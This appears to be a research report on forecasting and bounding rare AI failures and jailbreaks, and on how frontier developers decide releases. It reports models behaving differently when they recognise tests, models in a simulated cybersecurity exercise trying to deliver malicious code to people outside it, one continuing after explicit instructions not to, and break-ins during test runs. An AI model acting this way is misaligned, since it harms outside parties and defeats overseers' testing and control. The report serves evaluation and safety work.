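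Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, introduced a better estimator called SABER. It assumes that success rates vary across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. SABER picks the values of the distribution's two parameters, α and β, that make the observed successes most probable. It therefore treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as probably difficult rather than impossible.

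Let S(n) be the share of requests that have produced a harmful answer at least once after n attempts each. The most accurate version of SABER starts from the observed S(n) and predicts the share after a larger number of attempts, N:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000. A smaller α means that more requests have success rates close to zero, so the share rises more slowly.

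Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B), three attack methods and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about 6 at most, compared with an average of 12.04 for the simple method. In one case the true share was 75%, SABER predicted 74% and the simple method predicted 63%.

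They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. One method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A developer that tests each request once could therefore defend against the wrong method.

SABER's curve also shows that an ARIMA forecast can be too low when easy requests succeed first. Suppose a red team makes repeated attempts at 159 requests and counts a finding the first time each one succeeds. Each window is ten attempts per request, S(100) is 40% and α is 0.4. After 100 attempts, findings are falling by about 13% per window. An AR(1) model with a mean of zero that extended this decline would forecast 27 more findings in total. SABER's formula gives 57 more by the thousandth attempt, because the decline slows as the remaining requests get harder.

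These error figures come from a tenfold extrapolation on two fairly weak models. The method also assumes independent attempts and a fixed attacker, model and judge. In practice, attackers learn from failed attempts, which raises the risk, and developers can suspend accounts after a run of suspicious requests, which lowers it. SABER still suits a release decision better than a weekly count does, because it forecasts risk for a given amount of attacker effort.

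### How hostile users disturb the series

An accidental failure usually affects only the person who ran into it, but other people can copy a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe that works repeatedly.

Incidents come in bursts because users share jailbreaks. Suppose outsiders find one new jailbreak every four weeks on average, and 1,000 people use each one before the developer blocks it later that week. The average is 250 incidents a week, but 78% of weeks have none. A forecaster who treated the incidents as independent would expect a standard deviation of about 16, but the true figure is 500. Any given eight-week period has a 14% chance of having no incidents, and a forecast made at the end of one could easily be close to zero. Counting each jailbreak once gives a smoother series, but the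 series no longer shows whether one person or 1,000 people used each jailbreak.

People who find a jailbreak may also keep it to themselves, so a lack of reports is ambiguous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody outside the company has a working jailbreak. If half of the people with a jailbreak would report it within a month, a month of silence lowers that chance to about 33%. If only a tenth would, it lowers the chance only to about 47%. A bounty encourages reporting, but a finder who can make more money by using the jailbreak has a reason to stay quiet. Capture-recapture can't correct for this, because jailbreaks that finders never report don't appear in any sample.

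Both sides also react to each other. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the usual external filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in that test. A discovery curve that covered both weeks would have combined results from two different systems.

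Attackers also adapt, and Davies describes them as evolving together with defenders. When a developer blocks one method, attackers can vary it or try a new one. The number of findings may then rise just after a repair, when a software reliability growth model would forecast a fall.

The decision to stop testing can change how many jailbreaks are reported. Suppose 30 people are searching for jailbreaks to earn a bounty and ten are searching for their own purposes, and each finds one every ten months on average. The developer receives three reports a month. If it closes the bounty and the 30 leave, reports fall to zero, but the other ten still find one jailbreak a month between them. A forecast of few further reports would come true because the developer acted on it. Similarly, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data can break down once a government bases policy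 on it. App testers rarely have this problem, because closing a test gives customers no new reason to look for bugs.

### Hours per jailbreak

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which is consistent with Vassilev's argument about guardrails, but finding one can now take much more work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known jailbreak got past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes. The second system took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

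*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reported in May that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Developers defend some topics much more heavily than others, so this figure is not evidence that safeguards have stopped improving. In December, Davies put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Six hours for hacking tips may therefore be a considerable improvement.

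AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work developers put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's score on a science benchmark and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). The time needed to break a model can therefore jump when a developer adds a new layer of protection, which a capability trend would not predict.

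Forecasting hours per finding instead of findings per week corrects for changes in how long the team works. It also lets a developer compare the forecast with what an attacker might spend. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs $1,400. The series also remains informative when findings become rare. Weekly counts of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0 show little, but if three successive jailbreaks took 20, 45 and 110 hours, the model is probably getting harder to break.

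But individual search times vary a lot. If a tester is equally likely to succeed in every hour of searching, the standard deviation of the search time equals its mean. A single search of seven hours is then compatible with a true average from about 2 to 280 hours, and single search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Even with ten findings, the standard error would be about a third of the average. Real searches probably vary less, because even a lucky expert needs some time to develop a new attack, so AISI's comparison is likely to be stronger than this calculation suggests.

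The final search also usually ends without a finding. If the team in the example searches for another 150 hours and finds nothing, it knows only that the next jailbreak takes more than 150 hours to find. Ignoring the unfinished search gives an average of 58 hours per jailbreak. Dividing all 325 hours by the three findings gives 108, which is the better estimate if the chance of success stays constant. ARIMA has no standard way of including an unfinished search, but survival analysis does. Medical researchers use this branch of statistics to include patients who are still alive when a study ends.

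Hours per finding also measures only the work of the first person to find a jailbreak. AISI's expert needed ten minutes for the older system because somebody had already found and published a jailbreak. If a jailbreak that took seven hours to find becomes public, the next attacker may need only minutes. A large crowd can also succeed where each member would probably fail. If a novice needs 700 hours on average and 1,000 novices each try for ten minutes, there is about a 21% chance that at least one will succeed.

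Human hours may also stop being a good measure of effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers who use such tools would need to record computing costs too. For a release decision, cost per finding is probably still a better series than findings per week, as long as the team keeps a separate series for each topic and starts a new series when its tools change.

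### When a model recognises the test

A tester who searches exactly as an attacker would can still get misleading results if the model recognises the test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic which found that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. A model that can tell the difference may not act on it. AISI's December 2025 report describes an automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts for models that reasoned about deliberately underperforming. The search found none, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

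The discovery curve can fall because models recognise more of the tests, even if their behaviour in real use hasn't improved. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 tests on six successive versions of a model. Each version misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real use and in none of those it recognises. If the share it recognises rises from 0% to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%, the developer will find 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 cases of misbehaviour. An ARIMA model would probably forecast almost none for the next version, although users would still see misbehaviour at a rate of 10%.

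AISI encountered this problem when it investigated Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in its July 2026 cybersecurity test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined why it didn't try in the other runs.

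| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
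| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same count, but that count is more reassuring for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often if it faced smaller obstacles or became more capable.

The fall from Mythos 5 to later Anthropic models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models mentioned this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish whether they were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. For recognition alone to reduce the rate from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have had to recognise at least 98% of the tests and behave well in all of them. That seems unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a model can recognise a test without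 mentioning it, so its written reasoning can't show how much of the improvement is real. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which was true because the whole environment was simulated. It might attack less often if it believed that real people were at risk. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when it was a real person, and some models express similar beliefs in ordinary use.

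Testers need to watch how a model acts, not just ask it what it would do. In replays of the original incident, six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 extra pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was real and unconnected with the exercise, but it still attacked in every run. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

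Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Tests built from real tasks should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones. After release, the developer can compare how often the model misbehaves in these tests with how often it misbehaves on similar tasks in actual use. If it misbehaves in 1% of tests and 3% of real tasks, the difference may arise because the model recognises the tests, and a forecast based on the tests alone would be about a third of the real rate.

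## Stopping rules that bound the chance of an unseen failure

The fifth premise is that the number of findings indicates how much harm the remaining failures could do. Suppose the red team tests two models and gets the same weekly counts from both: 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3. The worst jailbreak left in one model would make it swear. The other model gives someone working help with a biological weapon once in every million uses. The team would have a 99.5% chance of missing that failure in 5,000 attempts. ARIMA would forecast nine more findings for each model, but at 10 million uses a day, the dangerous one would give that help about ten times a day.

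Before releasing either model, a manager needs an upper bound on how often a serious failure could occur without having been seen in testing. Several statistical methods can provide one without extrapolating from weekly counts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent tests. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures, so if the testers see none, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

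After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At 10 million uses a day, up to 3,000 failures a day are compatible with the evidence. The true number may be zero, but the team would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 attempts at each of 100 prompts, and each prompt either works nearly every time or never works. The team has then effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

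Unlike a discovery curve, the rule lets testers count only the failures they care about. If they count only catastrophic ones, the bound is the same whether they also found 40 trivial jailbreaks or none. But a catastrophe has to be extremely rare to be tolerable. To show with 95% confidence that a model with 10 million daily uses will cause fewer than one catastrophe every ten years on average, the team would need about 110 billion tests without a catastrophic failure. At one cent each, the tests would cost $1.1 billion. If 10,000 copies of the model each completed a test every ten seconds, testing would take about three and a half years, whereas OpenAI has recently replaced its models about every ten weeks.

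### The limits of reliability testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

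They asked what an observer with no earlier opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Engineers would have to test it for a billion hours without a failure before it had a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

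Running many copies at once shortens testing, but not enough for aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Reliability growth models do not solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. Later faults are harder to find, and repairing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures only 3.6-fold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in one experimental program and estimated that it would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation standard, and that finding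 the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

Other evidence can add confidence, but usually not much. Suppose a developer's last n products all met a standard and the next is just like them. If we again start by treating all success rates as equally likely, the chance that the next product will also meet the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, that is about 92%, which may be too high for the next frontier model because it is unlikely to be just like the last ten.

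Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and stressed that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing could show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could detect failures.

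Anthropic's 2026 incidents show that such a bound can be wrong when failures go unnoticed. Assuming that none of its 141,006 cybersecurity runs involved a break-in would have given an upper bound of one in 47,000 on the break-in rate. Anthropic later found six runs with break-ins, which put the actual rate at twice that bound.

### Good-Turing estimation

The rule of three ignores what the team did find. Good-Turing estimation uses that information, including the repeat reports that a discovery curve leaves out. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as:

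f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This works because when we set aside one observation at random, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind was seen once, which happens with probability f₁/n.

Suppose the red team has received 200 reports of successful attacks, covering its 40 distinct jailbreaks, and 18 of those jailbreaks appear in only one report each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new jailbreak is 18/200, or 9%. If 25 reports arrive next week, about two should describe new jailbreaks. ARIMA with a mean of zero gave almost the same forecast, but Good-Turing requires no assumption about the weekly trend.

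The team has to leave the model unrepaired while counting jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that developers block after the first report can't appear twice. The method is also least reliable when its estimate is lowest. If every jailbreak had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which is no more believable than an ARIMA forecast from a record of zeros.

Böhme brought this method to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. In fuzzing, a "species" might be the path an input takes through the program, and a bug that nobody has seen also counts as a new species. If a campaign has found no bugs, the chance of discovering any new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a bug. A client could ask for a bound of one in 100 million, and the tester could estimate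 how much more fuzzing is needed to reach it.

This bound can be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which one run enters a rarely visited branch and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. After 100 runs, 1,021 pieces have been seen only once, so the formula gives 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On real programs, testers who stopped when this estimate was low enough wasted a seventh as much time as those who used the ordinary estimate.

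Adaptive fuzzers can produce false reassurance, which is a more serious problem than wasted time. These programs learn from inputs that reached new code and generate more like them, so their chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. Reaching the level of safety they reported might take a campaign many times longer, perhaps by orders of magnitude. A red team also learns from its successes, so estimates based on its testing can be too low for the same reason.

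### The most common failure nobody has seen

Good-Turing estimates the total chance of seeing a new failure, but not how that chance is divided among failures. A total of 1% might consist of 10,000 failures that each happen once in a million uses, or of a single failure that happens once in 100. With a few hundred more tests, a developer could easily find and fix the single failure.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, put an upper bound on the most common kind that has not yet appeared. The simplest version extends the rule of three to M possible kinds:

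ln(M/α)/n

Here α is the accepted chance of error, usually 0.05. If testers have a list of 1,000 kinds of failure and run 10,000 tests, every kind they have not seen has a probability below about 0.1%. That is roughly three times the bound for a single kind, because the bound has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Setting M to the number of kinds still unseen gives too low a bound, because the same data determine which kinds those are. Colombi and colleagues derive tighter bounds that use the data properly, including one for when the number of kinds is unknown.

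To turn a bound into a stopping rule, the team chooses the lowest frequency it cares about and tests until the bound falls below that level. With 1,000 kinds and a threshold of one in 10,000, the simplest version requires about 99,000 tests.

In simulations with 1,500 species and a threshold of 0.5%, rules of this type missed almost none of the species above the threshold. Colombi and colleagues compared them with a common ecological rule, which stops when the species already seen make up an estimated 99% of all individuals. When rare species were scarce, the ecological rule usually stopped too early, and in one case it missed about 10% of the species above the threshold. It can also fail to stop if the person removing duplicates occasionally mistakes a repeat for a new finding, because these false discoveries can keep the estimate from ever reaching 99%. With such errors, the new rules still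 stopped after a moderate number of samples.

They also applied their method to a survey of North American birds, in which the number of species found rose quickly over the first 1,000 or so routes and then leveled off. Observers still found slightly more than 50 previously unseen species on the remaining 2,000 or so routes. The bound would let a planner decide whether any of the missing species could be common enough to justify the extra work.

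The bounds are conservative because they have to hold in the worst case. A follow-up, *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026), gets narrower bounds by assuming a general pattern for how common the different kinds are. That assumption may suit a survey of birds better than a search for catastrophic failures, where an unusual pattern could be the main danger.

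### Forecasting from near misses

A request that produced no harmful answer in a test may still have had a considerable chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it will produce a specified harmful behaviour. If that behaviour is an exact sentence, they can calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. If many different answers would be harmful, they have to sample the model repeatedly, which takes more computation.

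Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century. It suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests that reach a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line and extend it to a larger number of requests.

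Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests typically works once in 100 million attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 once in a million. The method then gives these forecasts:

| Number of requests | Success rate of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

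A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had measured. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, they report that 72% were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

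With 10,000 measured requests, a forecast for 10 million uses is just within the tested range, and a model used 10 million times a day would reach that number on the first day after release. The experiments also drew the test and later requests from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. SABER, by contrast, forecasts what happens when an attacker repeats the same requests. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, which would shorten the extrapolation and reveal changes in what users ask.

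Someone still has to name a harmful behaviour before the method can forecast how often it will occur. The method could have forecast how often a model would explain how to make chlorine gas, one of the behaviours in the experiments, but it would not have shown testers that they should also look for break-ins at outside companies.

### Checking the results too often

Test teams usually check their results every week rather than waiting until the end. They are most likely to stop when the results look good, which makes ordinary confidence levels wrong.

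Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly at the limit its developer set. A team that runs an ordinary test once at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate differs from the limit. If the team tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one such error is about 19%, and with 20 batches it is about 25%. About half of these errors would make the model look safer than it is. With unlimited data and constant checking, the team is certain to make such an error eventually.

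Anytime-valid tests let the team check the results whenever it likes. They work like a series of bets against a claim. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes it on each new result, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches $20. For an error rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

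For example, a team might want to reject the claim that a model fails at least once in 1,000 uses, and bet that the true rate is one in 10,000. Each clean test multiplies the stake by 0.9999/0.999, a gain of about 0.09%, and each failure divides it by ten. The stake reaches $20 after 3,327 clean tests, and each failure along the way adds about 2,560 more. The rule of three would need about 3,000 tests, but it doesn't allow for any failures. Being able to check the results at any time therefore adds only about 330 tests in this example.

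The data-dependent stopping rules for unseen species have a less secure guarantee, because they check a bound repeatedly and stop when it is low. Colombi and colleagues prove their bounds only for a sample size fixed in advance, though the error rates in their simulations were still at or below 5%.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting approach to audits in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing earlier results. It tests two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the model meets a minimum score in every sufficiently large group of inputs. The second is that the auditor's search will find a group where it does not. Rejecting the first establishes that the model has a weakness, and rejecting the second means that the model has passed this particular audit.

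An auditor can detect a weakness quickly. Suppose the model is supposed to answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every group, and the auditor bets that it answers only 70% correctly in one of them. Each wrong answer triples the auditor's stake and each right one reduces it by 22%, so four wrong answers in nine questions are enough to detect the weakness. In experiments with simulated weaknesses in chemistry, an auditor who knew where to look typically needed 15 to 25 questions.

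Declaring a pass takes longer because the search for a weakness could still succeed until the auditor's chosen budget of m tests runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before then. They recommend a larger budget when the stakes are high or the weakness might be rare.

Even then, auditors who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly from every known group, often passed models that had a real weakness. The statistics were correct, since those searches had not found one. A pass is evidence that the whole model is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists. The experiments were also limited to groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, so a pass would do little to rule out a failure that happens once in a million uses.

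### Stopping a measurement early

Frontier evaluations often have the narrower purpose of measuring how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. AISI's optstop ends such an evaluation early when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It applies both rules to repeated attempts at one task and to whole groups of tasks. If neither rule is met, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

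In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch describes an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, or 2,000 trials. Across nine settings, optstop cut this to between 60 and 860 trials, a reduction of 57% to 97%, and led to the same overall conclusions as the full run. An evaluation that starts with fewer trials would probably save less. AISI suggests trying the tool first on finished evaluations, then having it report when it would have stopped a live one, and only then letting it stop evaluations itself.

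These savings do not carry over to a search for rare failures. Sixty trials may be enough to establish that a model solves about half of a set of maths problems, but if 60 safety tests found no failures, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 5%. optstop requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, which reduces this risk for a harmful ability that testers are already measuring. It can't help with a failure that none of the tasks would reveal.

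### Which premises the methods still need

None of these methods needs to assume a fixed number of faults, because they estimate how often failures happen rather than how many faults exist. But their results apply only to the version of the model that the team tested.

| Method | Stable target | Stable search | Representative tests | Counts track harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Needed | Needed: all tests must come from the same mix | Needed | Not needed if testers count only serious failures |
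| Good-Turing | Needed, with no repairs during the count | Needed | Needed to estimate users' risk | Needed: every new kind counts equally |
| Bound on the most common unseen kind | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed below the chosen threshold |
| Extreme-value forecast | Needed | Needed: later requests must come from the same source | Needed | Not needed if testers choose the right behaviour |
| Anytime-valid audit | Needed | Not needed to establish a weakness, but a pass depends on a strong search | Needed within each group | The score must reflect harm |
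| optstop | Needed | Needed: the tasks and settings must stay the same | Needed to apply the score to real use | The score must reflect harm |

An update makes even a long clean record weaker evidence of safety. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, and the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing the repair cause a failure. A developer with 10,000 clean tests of the old version and 500 of the new one can bound the new version's rate of serious failures no lower than 0.6%, unless it has good evidence that the update did not make such failures more likely.

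## How developers decide to release, retest or withdraw a model

Developers seldom have a long clean record for the version they are about to release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, so when it released Fable 5.1 it had seen only the earlier model in public use. The largest developers publish frameworks that explain how they decide under these conditions.

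### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, calls for a written argument rather than a passing score. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

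Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report explaining whether its models' benefits justify their risks. Its specialists draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

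Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and the company decides what "significantly" means. A new model does not automatically require a new Risk Report. The policy sets no minimum length of testing and includes no discovery curve or forecast of the failures still to be found.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

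OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on fixed levels of capability. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. A major change to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it, can require a new assessment. The company's leadership makes the decisions with advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

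Google DeepMind also uses capability levels. Under *The Frontier Safety Framework*, its staff check throughout a model's life whether it has reached a level at which it could cause severe harm, and they prepare safeguards in advance. Google (2026) says its Launch Review forum approves each release. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April 2026 update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

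Outsiders do some of the testing, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check whether a weekly count fell because the model improved or because fewer red-teamers were working, which nobody can tell from a published chart.

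### Arguing from the last model to the next

Developers often save effort by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) argued that the model showed no new concerning tendencies and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk.

This is reasonable, but anything the old assessment missed carries over to the new one. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins from its cybersecurity tests. One of the models involved was Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. The break-ins fell far short of a catastrophe, so they do not refute the earlier judgement. Opus 5 also attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated challenges, but Anthropic did not have those results in July.

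Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses a similar argument on a larger scale. Part of its case that models have no severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is that earlier Anthropic models apparently had none. A run of good models gives only limited support for trusting the next one, and Anthropic adds other evidence, including a review of how it trained the models and experiments with training processes designed to go wrong. The report lists limitations that would also apply to forecasting, including that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

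### A buffer and a check that found nothing

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used something closer to a numerical forecast. It required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. The buffer was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability. In October 2024, the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results, because the science of evaluation was too immature for confident predictions about the right buffer size.

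The same revision lengthened the gap between full assessments from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Forecasters face the same choice, because shorter windows give an ARIMA model more data points, but testers who must produce a result for each window may put off the slow searches that find unfamiliar failures.

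According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, staff reviewed a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with the document that describes how Claude should behave. The review found nothing that existing processes were not already catching, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. A later rerun on another sample also flagged nothing.

That was a sensible way to close a campaign, because the other reviews continued and the rerun tested the decision. But a rerun of the same process will miss the same things as the original. Using a different process or planting a few conflicts would have shown whether the check could find them.

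### What happens after release

Developers continue to monitor a model after release. Google collects user feedback, analyses logs and follows social media for signs of misuse. When Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards flag queries about biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic automatically sends many of them to less capable models. Customers must also accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is long enough to investigate a recent attack, but if the records are then deleted, nobody can search them for a kind of failure discovered seven months later, as Anthropic's January break-in was.

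A model's safeguards can change within days. In a changelog to the Fable 5 *System Card* (2026), dated two days after release, Anthropic noted that the card had described only the initial version of its safeguards for AI development work. A day later, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives the card. A discovery curve could not have predicted the suspension, because the cause was external to the model.

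*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced that Anthropic has since expanded its cyber safeguards to stop people from using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. An answer that was acceptable before the change may now be a failure, so a red team that had been counting forbidden answers would need to start a new curve, even if the model were the same.

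Some failures also bypass the safeguard that testers are attacking. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, roughly 400,000 a day. The August Risk Report disclosed the gap and downgraded the company's February assessment. A bounty on the classifiers would not have found the gap, because contractors did not need a jailbreak while the classifiers were off.

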